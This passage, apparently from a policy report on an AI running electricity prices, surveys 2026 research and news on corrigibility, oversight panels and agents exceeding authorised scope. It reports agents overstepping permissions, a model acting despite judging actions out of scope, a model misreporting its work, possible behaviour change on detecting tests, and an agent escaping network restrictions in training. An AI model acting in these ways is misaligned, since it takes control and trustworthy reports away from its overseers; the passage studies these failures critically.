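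*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to stop an agent from trading safety for success at its task by giving it five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing its task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a breach of a higher goal. Nayebi proves that in the simplest version, the agent's best strategy is always to wait for a person's approval. Applied to electricity, the ranking would put a person in charge of every major price change, which is safe but removes much of the reason for having an AI ruler.

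*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. Each overseer scores every proposed action and a cautious baseline action, and the penalty grows with the difference between the scores. The method raises the penalty's weight after a harmful outcome and lowers it after harmless ones, so that harm stays near a rate the user chooses.

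The experimenters tested this on 300 programming tasks. The agent prepared three solutions to each, and in about half the tasks they told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Flawed solutions chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Overseers' penalty, with a 5% target for flaws | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the most cautious | 0% | 12.0% |

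The overseers kept flaws to the target but gave up about half of the successes. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that their method suits frequent, moderate harms better than very rare catastrophes, and that it needs a harmless baseline action. An electricity system often has no harmless option, and a national blackout is the kind of rare disaster people would most want to rule out.

### Do current systems stay within authorised scope?

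*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents by testing the agents. In 2026 they mainly tested whether an agent keeps to the limits of a task a user has given it. These limits are much simpler than a legal mandate. A user might let an agent read one folder and forbid it to delete anything, and a tester can check afterwards whether it complied.

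*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that four models, tested as agents on 286 tasks, acted outside their authorisation 19.2% of the time. They overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of the task than when someone planted malicious instructions. More reasoning effort did not consistently reduce overstepping, but asking the user before finishing could. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could complete by a permitted route but that also offered a tempting forbidden shortcut. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without a breach, so the breaches were mostly avoidable.

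Such rates depend heavily on how researchers design the test. In *ScopeBench* (2026), the agent can reach its goal only by crossing the boundary, so the results give an upper limit for cases where a permitted route exists. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if the instructions spell out the permitted scope, the agent only has to match its actions to the text, and the test no longer shows whether it can work out the limits for itself. An AI ruler would constantly have to work out such limits, because a phrase like "reliable supply" does not list what it permits.

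Companies have had the same problem with their most advanced models. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said it had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also did not always report accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had got better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain found it hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. An AI ruler would need both qualities, because if it ran the electricity system and gave up easily, it would be useless in a cold spell.

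On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs in simulated cybersecurity work, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model. Sometimes its reasoning identified an action as out of scope, and it took the action anyway. AISI had tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected the simulation.

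That explanation does not cover an AISI test in July, in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

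This evidence shows that some leading systems in 2026 broke limits much clearer than any central bank's, but it doesn't show how often an AI ruler would exceed a legal mandate. Better results would not settle that question either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. And an electricity system that never broke a task limit could still move €4 billion from customers to power companies.

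### Limits on aims and limits on instruments

Despite these results, there is a good case that an AI system could be easier to keep to a scope than a committee of officials. It can log every forecast and price, and experts can rerun its decisions. Its designers can also restrict its instruments more tightly than a statute can restrict an official's. In 2012 the ECB lowered borrowing costs with an announcement alone, but the electricity system might be able to act only by sending out a list of hourly prices. Separate software could then reject any list with a price above 60 cents. That limit would work even if the system had misread its mandate.

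*OverAct* (2026) offers some evidence for this approach. It studies agents that do more than a user's words allow, such as those that take further actions when the user only wants to check a bank balance. Giving agents an exact list of permitted tools substantially reduced this behavior without lowering the share of tasks completed. But lawmakers would find such lists harder to write than the researchers did, because the researchers knew which tools each task required and lawmakers rarely know in advance what an emergency will require.

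A short list of permitted actions also does not guarantee a small effect. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes an agent as having minor impact if it has few actions available or if its actions achieve little. Only the second condition is safe, because the electricity system has a single instrument and still affects every household. People also react to what they expect the system to do. If a steelmaker can predict that evening prices will double every winter, it may move abroad before the first increase.

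Logs and reruns would help judges assess a system's aims more than its side effects. A rerun can show whether the system would have set a different price if the steelworks had belonged to someone else. Judges would still depend on economists' estimates of how that price would have affected the steelworks, because nobody can rerun the economy. Auditors would also struggle with the volume of records. AISI staff read transcripts themselves to check for cheating in the capability tests they publish, but a system that set a new price every 15 minutes would make 35,040 decisions a year.

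Hard limits can have gaps, too. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. People also loosen limits under pressure, as the ECB did with its purchase caps in the pandemic, and whoever is allowed to change an AI ruler's limits will face the same pressure in a crisis.

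Lawmakers would do best to choose an instrument whose effects are capped. Parliament could keep control of electricity prices and give the system €300 million a year to pay factories that volunteer to use less power on the coldest evenings. Judges would still have to examine the system's aims, in case it overpaid a favoured firm, but it could not cost the public more than €300 million a year even if its aims were wrong. In a very harsh winter the money might run out, and parliament would then have to choose between a larger budget and power cuts.
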